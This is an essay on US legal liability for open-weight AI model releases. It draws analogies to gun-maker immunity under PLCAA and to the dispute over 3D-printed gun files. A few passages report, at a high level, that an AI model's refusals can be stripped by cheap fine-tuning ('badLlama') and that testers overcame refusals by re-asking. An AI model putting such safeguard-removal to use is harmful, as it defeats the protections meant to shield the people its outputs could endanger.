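# Gun-maker immunity and 3D-printed gun files as precedents for releasing open-weight AI models

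## Open-weight release and the two gun-law precedents

An open-weight release makes an AI model's trained parameters available for anyone to download. People who download them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, and the company that trained it cannot control what they do with it. US law has no settled rule on who is liable for the damage if someone uses the model to commit a crime, or on whether the government may require a licence before publication. Lawyers can look to two bodies of American gun law for guidance. One is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), a 2005 federal statute that bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The other grew out of a dispute that began in 2013 over files for 3D-printed guns.

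In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for AI legislation, among them that states should not penalise developers when third parties misuse their models. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's note to its clients, that this could lead to a liability shield like the one gun manufacturers have.

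### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model, and software adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. A California statute on the largest models, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a model weight in much the same way. Running a model requires only its weights and enough computing power. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models require specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

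A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on servers it controls, and customers send requests and get answers without ever receiving the weights. The company can therefore log what people ask, block some requests, close an account, fix a failed safeguard, or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people run. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded in a 2024 report that developers who release weights can neither rescind access nor moderate use. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who already have the files can go on sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host to receive a takedown demand. NTIA added that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so legal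 demands are easier to enforce against them than against a small model on a home computer.

Safeguards work little better. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this by training them further, which is called fine-tuning. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Open-Access AI* (2024) reported that a determined person could remove such safeguards for less than $200, and cited "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without its original safeguards. Safeguards also hardly hindered the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested recent open models on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again.

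NTIA acknowledges that closed models can be misused too, since users trick them into giving forbidden answers with cleverly worded prompts. The main difference is how developers can respond. A company that discovers the trick in its closed model can block it for every user the same day, while the publisher of an open model can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

Releasing a model's weights also does not make it open source, though companies often use that label. Nobel and colleagues explain that a downloader can adjust a model using its weights, but that rebuilding it or changing its basic design requires the training data and code, which Meta, for one, had withheld. Meta's licence for Llama listed prohibited uses, but NTIA says such licences are hard to enforce, and they seem unlikely to deter criminals.

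None of this makes release reckless in itself. Open models are dual-use, meaning they can serve lawful or harmful purposes, and the lawful uses are large. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company. AISI lists other benefits, including a stable base that no provider can change or withdraw, and some kinds of safety research that need direct access to weights. Much of the value comes from people who adapt a model to a trade or a language its maker knows little about. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) observe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that these people can also raise the danger unintentionally, because a legitimate improvement in a model's abilities may also make it better at causing harm. Two strangers may therefore stand between the developer and the victim, one who modified the model and one who misused it.

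### How far open models trail closed ones

The legal question would matter less if downloadable models were weak. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka cautions that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

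The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found in October that the top open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 scored 160, against 157 for a closed model from March, 162 for one from April, and 171 for the two leaders at the time of writing. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The October analysis also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

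The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between closed and open-weight models is shrinking. Hedlin says it is. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But for general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. A lag of three to seven months seems a fair reading for now. That is about how long defenders of computer networks have to prepare before an ability available only behind a company's controls becomes available without those controls.

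The gap also matters for assigning blame. NTIA recommended judging open models by their "marginal" risk, the danger they add beyond that already posed by closed models and older tools such as search engines. A defendant would have every reason to argue similarly that the criminal could have committed the crime without the model.

### The two precedents

The first precedent concerns who pays when someone commits a crime with a lawfully sold gun that works as intended. The shooter is plainly responsible but is often dead, in prison or without money, so victims and city governments have sued the companies that made and sold the gun. Congress barred most of these lawsuits in 2005. Model weights raise the same problem when someone does harm with a model that its developer had every right to publish. Lawyers call this downstream misuse, meaning harm done with a product by someone other than its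 maker or distributor.

The second precedent concerns whether the state may forbid the publication of a file or require a licence for it. A design file (CAD) describes the shape of a gun part, and a manufacturing file (CAM) is ready to drive the machine that makes it. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed put files for a printable pistol on the internet, and the federal government told it to take them down. The government acts without waiting for anyone to be harmed, because the files are free to copy and nobody can recall the copies. In that respect the files are much more like model weights than a steel pistol is. But a pistol file is for making a pistol, whereas a language model may be used mostly for tasks such as tax returns and homework.

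### The legal terms

Both precedents depend on general legal ideas, and an invented case can illustrate most of them. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights. A stranger removes the model's refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The staff lose access to their records, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer.

The family's most natural claim is negligence, which requires them to prove all four of its elements. The first is that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards that person. The second is breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable one would have. The third is causation, which requires both that the death would not have happened without the release and that the release was a proximate cause, one close enough to the death for the law to attach responsibility to it. The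 fourth is damage of a kind the law compensates, which includes death.

Duty is usually the hardest element to establish in such cases. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to make one person answer for another's crime, with exceptions that vary by state. Judges decide whether a duty exists as a question of law, so a defendant who wins on that question can end the case before it reaches a jury. OpenAI is attempting this in a Florida federal court, in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The publisher of an open model sees even less of what its users do than OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT on its own servers. This strengthens the publisher's argument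 that it could not have known a user's plans, but a plaintiff could reply that the publisher chose to release the model in a way that kept it from seeing them.

Product liability instead concerns the thing sold. A maker is liable for defects in a product's construction, design or warnings, and for some defects the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The family faces two obvious difficulties. A gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is not defective in the ordinary sense, and a model that writes working code on request may not be either. Courts also developed these rules for physical goods, and they disagree about how far software counts as a product.

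Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as safety in the streets. The classic case is a blocked highway. Governments bring most of these claims, and they may ask the court to order the defendant to stop the interference or pay to clean it up. A city that spent heavily on recovering from attacks carried out with one model might bring such a claim.

Immunity defeats claims like these even where the plaintiff could prove every element. In the invented case, the family would lose even if the developer's carelessness killed the patient. Some statutes protect only companies that meet stated conditions, an arrangement known as a safe harbor.

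Immunity from Congress usually works together with preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Negligence, product liability and nuisance are mainly state law, made by state judges and legislatures, but the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can eliminate a claim in all fifty states with one statute. Preemption need not favour the industry, because Congress can also replace state law with a federal obligation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies.

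A state's highest court has the final say on that state's negligence law. Federal courts hear many negligence cases, typically because the parties come from different states, but they apply state law. The US Supreme Court has the final say on the meaning of federal statutes and the Constitution. Courts in Ohio and California could therefore reach different conclusions about duty in the hospital case, but a federal immunity would mean the same thing in both states once the Supreme Court had interpreted it.

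### Precedent and analogy

Most of the gun cases are not precedents for AI in the strict sense. A higher court's ruling binds a lower court in the same system when the legal rule it laid down was necessary to the decision and covers the new case. PLCAA covers firearms, ammunition and their parts, and none of its clauses mentions AI, so a ruling on what a clause means cannot give an AI developer immunity.

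A court deciding an AI case must follow a gun case only where the gun case states a general rule. For example, if the Supreme Court explains in a suit against a gun maker what federal law means by aiding and abetting (knowingly and substantially helping another person commit a wrong), lower courts must follow that explanation in cases about other products too. The same would be true of a Supreme Court ruling on when computer code counts as speech, but a federal appeals court's ruling on that point would bind only the federal courts in its region.

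The gun-law precedents otherwise apply to open-weight models only by analogy. Judges may borrow the reasoning if they find the situations alike, but they may disagree about whether a difference matters enough to reject it. Legislators have even more freedom, since they can copy the gun statute, improve on it, or treat it as an example to avoid.

### What the comparison has to settle

Applying the gun precedents to open weights requires answering four questions. Does the distributor of a dangerous but lawful thing owe a duty to strangers whom its users may hurt? Did the distribution cause the harm if a criminal freely chose to act and perhaps had other tools available? Does a statute shield the distributor anyway? Does the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protect publishing?

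To answer that last question, a court must first decide whether the free-speech clause covers a string of numbers at all and, if it does, whether it protects them from the particular law at issue. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before publication, for instance by requiring a licence. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

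The family in the hospital case, suing for negligence, would have to win on all four questions. A government that wanted to license releases in advance would not have to prove duty or causation, but it would need a statute authorizing it to do so, and the licensing requirement would have to be constitutional.

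## Lawsuits against gun makers before 2005

Before 2005, gun makers in many states had no immunity and faced ordinary state tort law, as an open-weight developer without immunity would. Shooting victims, the families of those killed, and later cities sued the makers under various legal theories, but most of them lost.

### Strict liability for cheap handguns

A robber shot Olen Kelley in the chest at the Maryland grocery store where he worked. The gun was a small, cheap revolver designed by the German company Rohm. Kelley sued under strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. The case, *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.*, reached the Supreme Court of Maryland in 1985.

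The court first held that the established forms of strict liability did not apply. One covers abnormally dangerous activities, but Maryland confined it to hazards tied to the use of land, such as a petrol station's leaking tanks. Another covers defective products, but the revolver had worked as intended. The judges reasoned that a car is not defective just because a driver can run down pedestrians with it, though it is if its fuel tank is placed where it explodes in a collision. Some states let juries call a design defective if its risks outweigh its usefulness, but the Maryland judges said this test applied only when something had gone wrong with the product.

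The court then created a new liability for "Saturday Night Specials", a loose name for handguns that are short-barrelled, easy to hide, inaccurate and badly made. Congress had restricted imports of such guns in 1968. Maryland law allowed people to carry handguns only for purposes such as police work, sport and protecting a home or business, and these guns were nearly useless for those purposes. The court concluded that their makers knew, or ought to have known, that the main use was crime. It cited a magazine report that a salesman for Rohm's American subsidiary had recommended one model for shops near a "ghetto area". The judges thought a company selling such a gun was more at fault than an innocent person shot with it.

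The new rule covered everyone in the chain of sale, including the shop. It applied only if the shooting was a crime in which the victim took no part. A judge also had to find that the gun had enough of the suspect features before a jury could consider the matter. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that attempts to hold gun makers liable had failed in nine states. Courts elsewhere largely declined to follow Maryland. In 1988, Maryland's legislature abolished the liability and set up a board to decide which handguns shops could sell.

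### Negligent marketing

Other plaintiffs accepted that the guns worked properly but objected to how companies sold them. In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, which began in a New York federal court in 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers. They alleged that the makers shipped more guns to states with weak laws than lawful buyers there would buy, knowing that traffickers would take the surplus to places like New York. The plaintiffs wanted makers to supply only dealers with real shops, limit bulk purchases, and train sales staff to spot straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another.

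Seven plaintiffs went to trial against 25 gun makers. Investigators had recovered only one of the guns, so most of the plaintiffs could not say which company had made the weapon. The judge let them use market-share liability, under which each company pays in proportion to its sales. In 1999 the jury found that 15 of the makers had distributed their guns carelessly, but it awarded damages only to Stephen Fox and his mother. A friend had shot Fox and left him permanently disabled. The friend could not remember how he got the gun, though other evidence suggested he had bought it from the boot of a car. The jury set damages at $4 million, of which three companies had to pay about $522,000 in total, based on their shares of the national handgun market.

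The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed these claims. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals unanimously answered that the makers owed these plaintiffs no duty of care and that market-share liability did not apply.

The makers could foresee that criminals would get some of their guns, but the judges held that foreseeing a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. A duty to control someone else's conduct usually comes from a relationship, such as that between an employer and an employee or a landlord and a tenant. The relationship puts the defendant in a good position to prevent the harm and limits how many people can sue. The court recalled an earlier case in which a landlord had left a building's door locks broken and an attacker dragged a passer-by inside. The landlord might have owed a duty to tenants,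 but not to everyone who used the pavement. Gun makers would have owed a duty to potentially every victim of gun violence. Their guns also passed through at least a distributor and a shop before reaching a gunman, and usually then through a series of later owners or a thief.

The plaintiffs also could not show which precaution would have stopped which crime. The husband of Katina Johnstone, one of the original plaintiffs, was killed with a revolver that a burglar had stolen from its lawful owner two weeks earlier. Better training for shop staff would hardly have prevented that theft. Too little was known about the history of the gun used to shoot Fox to tell whether any precaution would have helped. The trial judge had estimated that careless marketing raised the risk by 33%, and the higher court remarked that this left a significant chance that the unrecovered guns had been sold with proper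 care. The precautions would also have cut off many honest dealers, and the plaintiffs had no statistics showing that the types of dealer they wanted to exclude supplied more crime guns.

Those statistics might have changed the result. Federal figures for 1998 showed that 1.2% of dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns traced to dealers still in business. The court warned that some of those dealers might simply sell a lot of guns, and noted that federal agents did not share trace results with makers. The plaintiffs' own police witnesses thought makers should not investigate traffickers themselves, because they might endanger undercover officers. But the judges said a maker might well owe a duty to stop supplying a distributor if it knew, or had reason to know, that the distributor was consistently selling large numbers of guns into the trafficking market. Under this doctrine, called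 negligent entrustment, people are liable for handing a dangerous object to someone they should know is likely to misuse it. The decision therefore left open the possibility that a plaintiff with better evidence about particular sellers could succeed.

Market-share liability failed for a different reason. New York had adopted it for DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula and that injured people years after their mothers took it. Each company's sales were a fair measure of the danger it had created. Guns and their makers' sales practices varied, so a careful company with large sales would have paid more than a reckless one with small sales.

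### The assault pistol case

In *Merrill v. Navegar*, the maker of the guns was known. On 1 July 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building, then killed himself. Two of his three guns were TEC-DC9 pistols made by Navegar, a Florida company. He had bought both pistols new in Nevada through licensed dealers. Survivors and relatives argued that Navegar was negligent to sell the general public a weapon that suited mass killing and had no legitimate civilian use. A state appeals court let the claim go ahead because it found that Navegar had a duty not to sell the pistol in a way that increased the danger guns already posed to society.

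The California Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to one in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001), relying on a 1983 state statute that barred plaintiffs in product liability cases from arguing that a gun was defective because its risks outweighed its benefits. The plaintiffs said their claim was for negligence, not a defect. The majority replied that a jury would still have to weigh the pistol's risks against its benefits, which the statute ruled out. *Merrill* is therefore better evidence of how a partial immunity works than of what negligence law would require without one.

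Justice Werdegar, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the claim. In her view, the plaintiffs objected to Navegar's choice of customers, since the company could have limited sales of the pistol to police and military units. She also pointed to evidence that Navegar's managers knew the gun attracted criminals. Justice Kennard voted with the majority but was dismayed that Navegar's marketing director had told a newspaper that police condemnation of the gun helped sales.

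Navegar's advertising did little to help the plaintiffs' case. One early brochure promised a finish with "excellent resistance to fingerprints", but nobody could show that Ferri had seen it, and he had not asked for the pistol by name. The legislature repealed the 1983 statute the year after the ruling, so California's gun makers lost its protection three years before Congress acted.

### Public nuisance suits by cities

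From 1998, more than thirty cities and counties sued the gun industry, mostly for public nuisance. This theory let a city sue over the whole flow of illegal guns without tracing a particular gun to a particular shooting. Chicago and Cook County claimed over $433 million for policing, medical care and prosecutions between 1994 and 1998, and sought court orders changing how companies sold guns. Chicago had strict handgun laws, and its police had sent undercover officers into suburban gun shops. The city alleged that the shops sold to people whose words or behaviour showed they meant to use the guns illegally, and that makers kept supplying such shops despite gun-tracing data.

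In November 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the case, as JURIST reported in *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits* (2004). The judges doubted that the public had a right to be free from the risk that some people would misuse a lawful product. They reasoned that such a right would let cities sue brewers over drunk drivers and phone makers over distracted ones. They accepted that a lawful business could create a nuisance, but in a heavily regulated trade the city had to show that the companies had broken the rules or been negligent. The city had not pointed to specific violations by these companies, and the makers and distributors owed it no duty that could support a negligence claim.

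The shops were a harder case because they had dealt with the buyers face to face. The court rejected their argument that a seller can never be liable for a nuisance once it has given up control of the product. It also thought a jury might reasonably find that the shops' sales had contributed to the harm. But the claim against them failed on proximate cause, because the alleged nuisance came from many separate crimes by people the shops did not control, and other sellers would make the sales if these shops stopped. The city could not recover its costs either, since taxpayers normally pay for police and emergency services even when someone's negligence makes them necessary.

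Ohio's highest court had ruled the other way in 2002, by four votes to three. Cincinnati had sued fifteen makers, a distributor and three trade associations, according to *City of Cincinnati v. Beretta*, an account by Brady, the gun-control group that helped bring the case. The Ohio judges held that selling a product could be a public nuisance if it unreasonably interfered with a public right. They also viewed control differently. The companies did not control the gunmen, but Cincinnati alleged that they controlled the creation and supply of the illegal market, and the court treated that market as the nuisance. The court also allowed the city to seek to recover the cost of its public services.

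The Indiana Supreme Court also let a city's suit against gun makers proceed, in *City of Gary Ex Rel. King v. Smith & Wesson Corp* (2003). The lower courts had thrown out most of Gary's suit, leaving only a nuisance claim against dealers over straw purchases. The Supreme Court let the city challenge certain sales practices of all the defendants, reasoning that a lawful activity can be a nuisance if the way someone carries it on imposes costs on others. The Illinois judges found this unconvincing, partly because the Indiana court had relied on a case about a farmer's pigs, where the trouble came from how the farmer used his own land.

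Both rulings came before trial, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Ohio also requires less detail in a complaint than Illinois does. *Ohio Supreme Court Revives Cincinnati Reckless Lawsuit* (2002), by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, stressed that the majority had expressly declined to predict who would win. Neither Cincinnati nor Gary had to prove its case at trial. According to Court News Ohio, Cincinnati dropped its suit in 2003, and Ohio amended its product liability law in 2005 and 2007 to limit such claims. Gary pursued its suit for 26 years. *NSSF Praises Indiana Court Decision to End City of Gary Lawsuit* (2026), an industry statement in The Shooting Wire, reports that Indiana's Court of Appeals ordered the trial court to dismiss the case under a new state law that lets only the state sue the gun industry.

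### Settlements and legal bills

The suits had some effect even without a final judgment. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest handgun makers, signed an agreement with the federal government and a number of cities. It promised to fit locks to its handguns, work on guns that only their owners could fire, and sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. Those dealers could not sell at gun shows unless every seller there ran background checks, and the company had to drop any dealer with a disproportionate number of crime guns. These terms resembled what the *Hamilton* plaintiffs had wanted. In return, the federal government gave up a planned lawsuit and several cities agreed to drop the company from their suits.

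Gun owners and dealers boycotted Smith & Wesson, its sales fell, and in 2001 its British parent sold the company for a fraction of what it had paid. No other big maker signed the agreement, and the Bush administration did not enforce it. Smith & Wesson lost customers to rivals that had not accepted the same restrictions, which is an argument for setting such rules by law.

The second settlement followed the sniper shootings around Washington, D.C., in October 2002, in which two men killed ten people. Their rifle, made by Bushmaster, had disappeared from a gun shop in Tacoma, Washington, that could not account for more than 200 guns. Because the victims could identify both the rifle and a shop with a record of losing guns, they came much closer to the kind of evidence New York's judges had found missing in *Hamilton*. After a judge refused to dismiss the suit, the shop agreed in 2004 to pay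 $2 million, and Bushmaster agreed to pay $550,000. The settlement set no legal precedent, and Bushmaster did not admit fault.

Legal fees probably cost the industry far more than damages did. The industry's supporters in Congress said those fees had totaled more than $200 million by 2005, citing the industry's own figure.

### The argument over immunity

The gun industry argued that the lawsuits could ruin it even if it eventually won them. Dozens of governments were suing at once, and even a defendant with a good case had to pay lawyers for years. Gun makers were also much smaller than the tobacco companies that states had sued in the 1990s, and a single large verdict might have bankrupted several of them.

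The industry also complained that cities were using lawsuits to regulate guns. City councils could not make rules for gun shops in other towns, and legislatures had declined to do so, so the cities were asking judges instead. A Florida appeals court made a similar point when it rejected a suit by Miami-Dade County, calling it an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary". The law firm Reed Smith (2001) told clients that the *Merrill* plaintiffs hoped to restrict the supply of guns by making guns unprofitable. Supporters of immunity added that one state's jury could in effect set sales rules for the whole country.

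The plaintiffs replied that negligence law requires only reasonable care, and that existing regulation left large gaps. Federal law required licences and background checks, but it did not generally limit how many guns a dealer could sell to one person. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had no power over guns. If a small share of dealers supplied most of the traced crime guns, makers could reduce trafficking at modest cost by no longer supplying the worst dealers. Without the threat of liability, they had little reason to try.

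Opponents of a federal law also said that the states could deal with weak suits themselves. *A Defeat in Illinois for Suits Asking the Gun Industry to Better Screen Customers*, a FindLaw commentary on the Illinois rulings, made this point. Courts in New York, Illinois, Florida and elsewhere had indeed dismissed such claims without help from Congress. Georgia's legislature also passed a law against city suits in 1999 with the backing of the National Rifle Association, which planned bills in numerous other states, according to *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001), a law journal article named after the New York case. By 2005 more than thirty states had some protection of this kind.

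That record weakens the claim that damages threatened to ruin the industry. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about legal costs, because a company pays its lawyers even when a court dismisses the case, and the Gary suit lasted a quarter of a century without a trial. A narrower law could have made weak suits cheaper to dismiss while still allowing cases like the one against the Tacoma gun shop. The exceptions Congress wrote into PLCAA determine how far it still allows such cases.

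## How the 2005 immunity statute works

PLCAA took effect on 26 October 2005. It bars anyone from bringing a "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court, and it required judges to dismiss pending ones immediately. Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines such an action as a civil or administrative case against a manufacturer or seller of a "qualified product", or against a trade association, over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product. The definition excludes six kinds of case.

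The definition covers suits brought by a "person", including a government, for remedies that include damages, fines, court orders and abatement (an order to end a nuisance). The city suits of the 1990s would therefore have met this part of the definition, just as a victim's claim would.

Judges first check whether a case fits the Act's definition and then whether an exception applies, according to *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide by the gun-control group Everytown Law for lawyers who sue gun companies. Defendants usually raise the Act at the start, in a motion to dismiss. A company that wins at that point avoids most of the legal costs the industry had complained about.

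### Covered companies and products

A gun manufacturer can claim immunity under the Act only if it is in the business of making the product and holds a federal licence to do so. Importers and dealers also need licences to qualify, but ammunition sellers do not, because federal law does not require a licence to sell ammunition. A trade association qualifies if it is a non-profit business body and at least two of its members are covered manufacturers or sellers.

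Some defendants have no immunity because they do not meet the licence requirement. In *Ileto v. Glock, Inc.* (2009), China North, a foreign gun maker without an American licence, argued that it was a covered seller because it also sold ammunition. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument because the plaintiffs were suing over China North's guns. Glock's Austrian parent company has conceded in a Minnesota case that the Act does not protect it, although its licensed American subsidiary can still invoke the Act.

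A qualified product is a firearm, ammunition, or a component part of either, that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce. Federal law counts the frame or receiver, the core part of a gun, as a firearm itself. Accessories are not covered, and courts disagree about how to distinguish them from components. A Nevada trial court decided that a 100-round magazine was an accessory because the gun could fire without it. A New York appeals court held that a lock replacing a rifle's magazine release was a component, even though the rifle could fire a single shot without it.

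### Misuse by someone else

In March 2016 a fourteen-year-old in Pennsylvania took the magazine out of a pistol, assumed the gun was empty and pulled the trigger. A round was still in the chamber, and it killed his friend J.R. Gustafson, who was thirteen. J.R.'s parents sued the manufacturer, Springfield Armory, and the shop that sold the pistol, alleging a defective design and inadequate warnings.

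The parents argued that the Act did not apply because the companies' own failings had contributed to the death. Congress wrote in the Act's statement of purposes that it meant to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by other people's misuse. Justice Mundy, writing for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc* (2025), rejected the argument because the word "solely" does not appear in the definition, and a statement of purposes cannot narrow clear operative text. The parents' reading would also have made some exceptions pointless. If a company's own wrongdoing always took a case outside the Act, Congress would not have needed an exception for companies that knowingly break the law.

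The Act can therefore protect a company whose carelessness helped cause a death. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected to this in 2005. In a speech quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), she said that people are generally liable for their own negligence even if others are liable too.

Misuse includes breaking a civil law on the use of guns, and a crime counts even without a conviction. In a Maryland case, the family of a Walmart employee sued the company for selling him the gun he used to kill himself. Suicide is not a crime in Maryland, but Walmart argued that he had fired the gun on someone else's land without written permission, which is illegal there. The judge eventually agreed that this brought the case within the definition, but found that two exceptions applied. In January 2026 a jury returned a verdict of $10.5 million against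 Walmart.

Some cases fall outside the definition because the claims do not result from anyone's misuse of a gun. Owners of Sig Sauer's P320 pistol have sued over injuries, alleging that the gun fired without anyone pulling the trigger, and PLCAA did not block those suits. San Francisco's district attorney sued sellers of gun-making kits for misleading customers about the law, and a judge held that the relief sought did not result from misuse of a gun.

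### Five of the six exceptions

An exception only lifts the federal bar on a suit. The Act creates no right to sue, so a plaintiff still needs a valid claim under some other law, usually a state's. The exceptions therefore allow more kinds of claims in some states than in others.

Victims of careless shops most often need the Act's exception for negligent entrustment, the doctrine that New York's judges had left open in *Hamilton*. It requires that the seller "knows, or reasonably should know" of the danger, and that the person who receives the gun then uses it dangerously. Everytown Law describes a Missouri case with unusually clear facts. On 25 June 2012, a mother telephoned Odessa Gun & Pawn and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and she killed her father with it. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc.* (2016), the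 Missouri Supreme Court held that the Act barred the mother's ordinary negligence claim but not her claim for negligent entrustment.

She would probably have lost in Texas. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in a case about a rifle used in a mass shooting, that people who lend things can be sued for negligent entrustment but sellers cannot. In 2015 a Wisconsin jury awarded $5.7 million to two Milwaukee police officers shot with a gun from an obvious straw sale, and they later settled for $1 million. But a federal court in Minnesota has twice held that a straw buyer who passes a gun on does not "use" it, which would put most straw sales outside this exception.

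The same clause allows claims against sellers for negligence per se, a doctrine that treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness in itself. Whether such a claim can proceed also depends on the state. A Walmart in Missouri allegedly let a convicted felon choose a gun while a companion signed for it, and the felon then shot people at a Jewish community centre in Kansas. In 2016 a federal judge allowed a negligence per se claim under Missouri law but not under Kansas law. A Missouri appeals court has since disagreed with that reading of Missouri law. Both parts of this exception apply to a manufacturer only if it is also a seller.

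Manufacturers can be sued under the exception for companies that knowingly violate a law on selling or marketing guns, which the US Supreme Court interpreted for the first time in 2025. Three other exceptions see less use:

- Victims can sue someone with a conviction under a federal law against handing over a gun for use in a serious crime, or under a similar state law. The Pennsylvania judges also relied on this clause to interpret the rest of the Act: Congress mentioned a conviction here, so it presumably did not require one where it left the word out.
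- A claim for breach of contract or warranty can go ahead if it concerns the purchase of the product. This helps a buyer whose gun is not what the seller promised, but a stranger hit by a bullet has usually bought nothing.
- The US Attorney General can still enforce the two main federal gun statutes, the Gun Control Act and the National Firearms Act. State attorneys general have no equivalent exception, so they must fit their cases into one of the others or show that the Act does not apply.

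An earlier version of the bill would also have let victims sue over a company's recklessness or "gross negligence". The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress left this out of the final law. Congress also did not adopt a proposal to exempt suits over injuries to children. The Act's clause on plaintiffs under 17 preserves only claims that already meet one of the first five exceptions.

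### Defective guns and criminal acts

The remaining exception allows suits over injuries "resulting directly from a defect in design or manufacture" if someone was using the gun as intended or in a foreseeable way. Congress greatly narrowed this exception for shootings that involve a crime. If a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury, so the claim fails however bad the design was.

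The Illinois Supreme Court applied this rule to a child in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009). A thirteen-year-old found his father's pistol, removed the magazine and, thinking the gun was empty, pointed it at a friend and fired. The friend died, and his estate sued the pistol's manufacturer, Beretta. A juvenile court had found that the boy committed involuntary manslaughter. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he had acted volitionally because he chose to point the gun and pull the trigger, even though he did not mean to hurt anyone.

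J.R. Gustafson's parents tried to distinguish their case from this one. They argued that a person who thinks a gun is empty has not chosen to fire it, and that a juvenile offence is not a crime. Justice Mundy replied that only the choice to pull the trigger mattered. She also thought Congress could not have meant a gun maker's immunity to depend on whether a judge sends a young offender to adult court, as Pennsylvania judges can in some cases. In 2025 the Kansas Supreme Court went further. A young adult had fired a gun while trying to take it apart in a car, hitting a passenger. Nobody charged him, but the judges held that he had committed the crime of firing a gun on a public road, so the exception did not apply.

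The defect exception can still apply when a very young child fires the gun. Enrique Chavez, a Los Angeles police officer, was driving with a Glock pistol under his seat when his three-year-old son got hold of it and shot him in the back, leaving him paralysed. Chavez argued that the pistol should have had a heavier trigger or another safety device. Glock answered that he had broken the law by storing the gun carelessly. A California appeals court let his claim proceed in 2012, reading Congress's wording to rule out the exception only when the act of firing is itself a crime, not when an earlier offence contributed to the shooting. Glock later settled.

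These cases show how the clause weakens the incentive to make guns safer. Some pistols cannot fire once the magazine is out, a feature that would have prevented the deaths in both *Adames* and *Gustafson*. Under the clause, a manufacturer that leaves out this feature would not have to pay for that kind of accident if the child's act counts as a crime. A similar clause for AI would defeat the family's claim in the invented hospital case, since the hacker's crime would be the sole proximate cause of the patient's death even if the developer had botched a safeguard.

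### Licences, serial numbers and sales records

Congress justified the immunity partly by finding that guns are "heavily regulated by Federal, State, and local laws". The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of making guns to hold a federal licence, and licensed makers must engrave a serial number on each frame or receiver. A licensed dealer runs a background check on the buyer and keeps records of the sale. The buyer signs a form certifying that the gun is for them, and lying on the form is a crime. When police recover a gun, they can use its serial number to trace it to the first person to buy it from a dealer.

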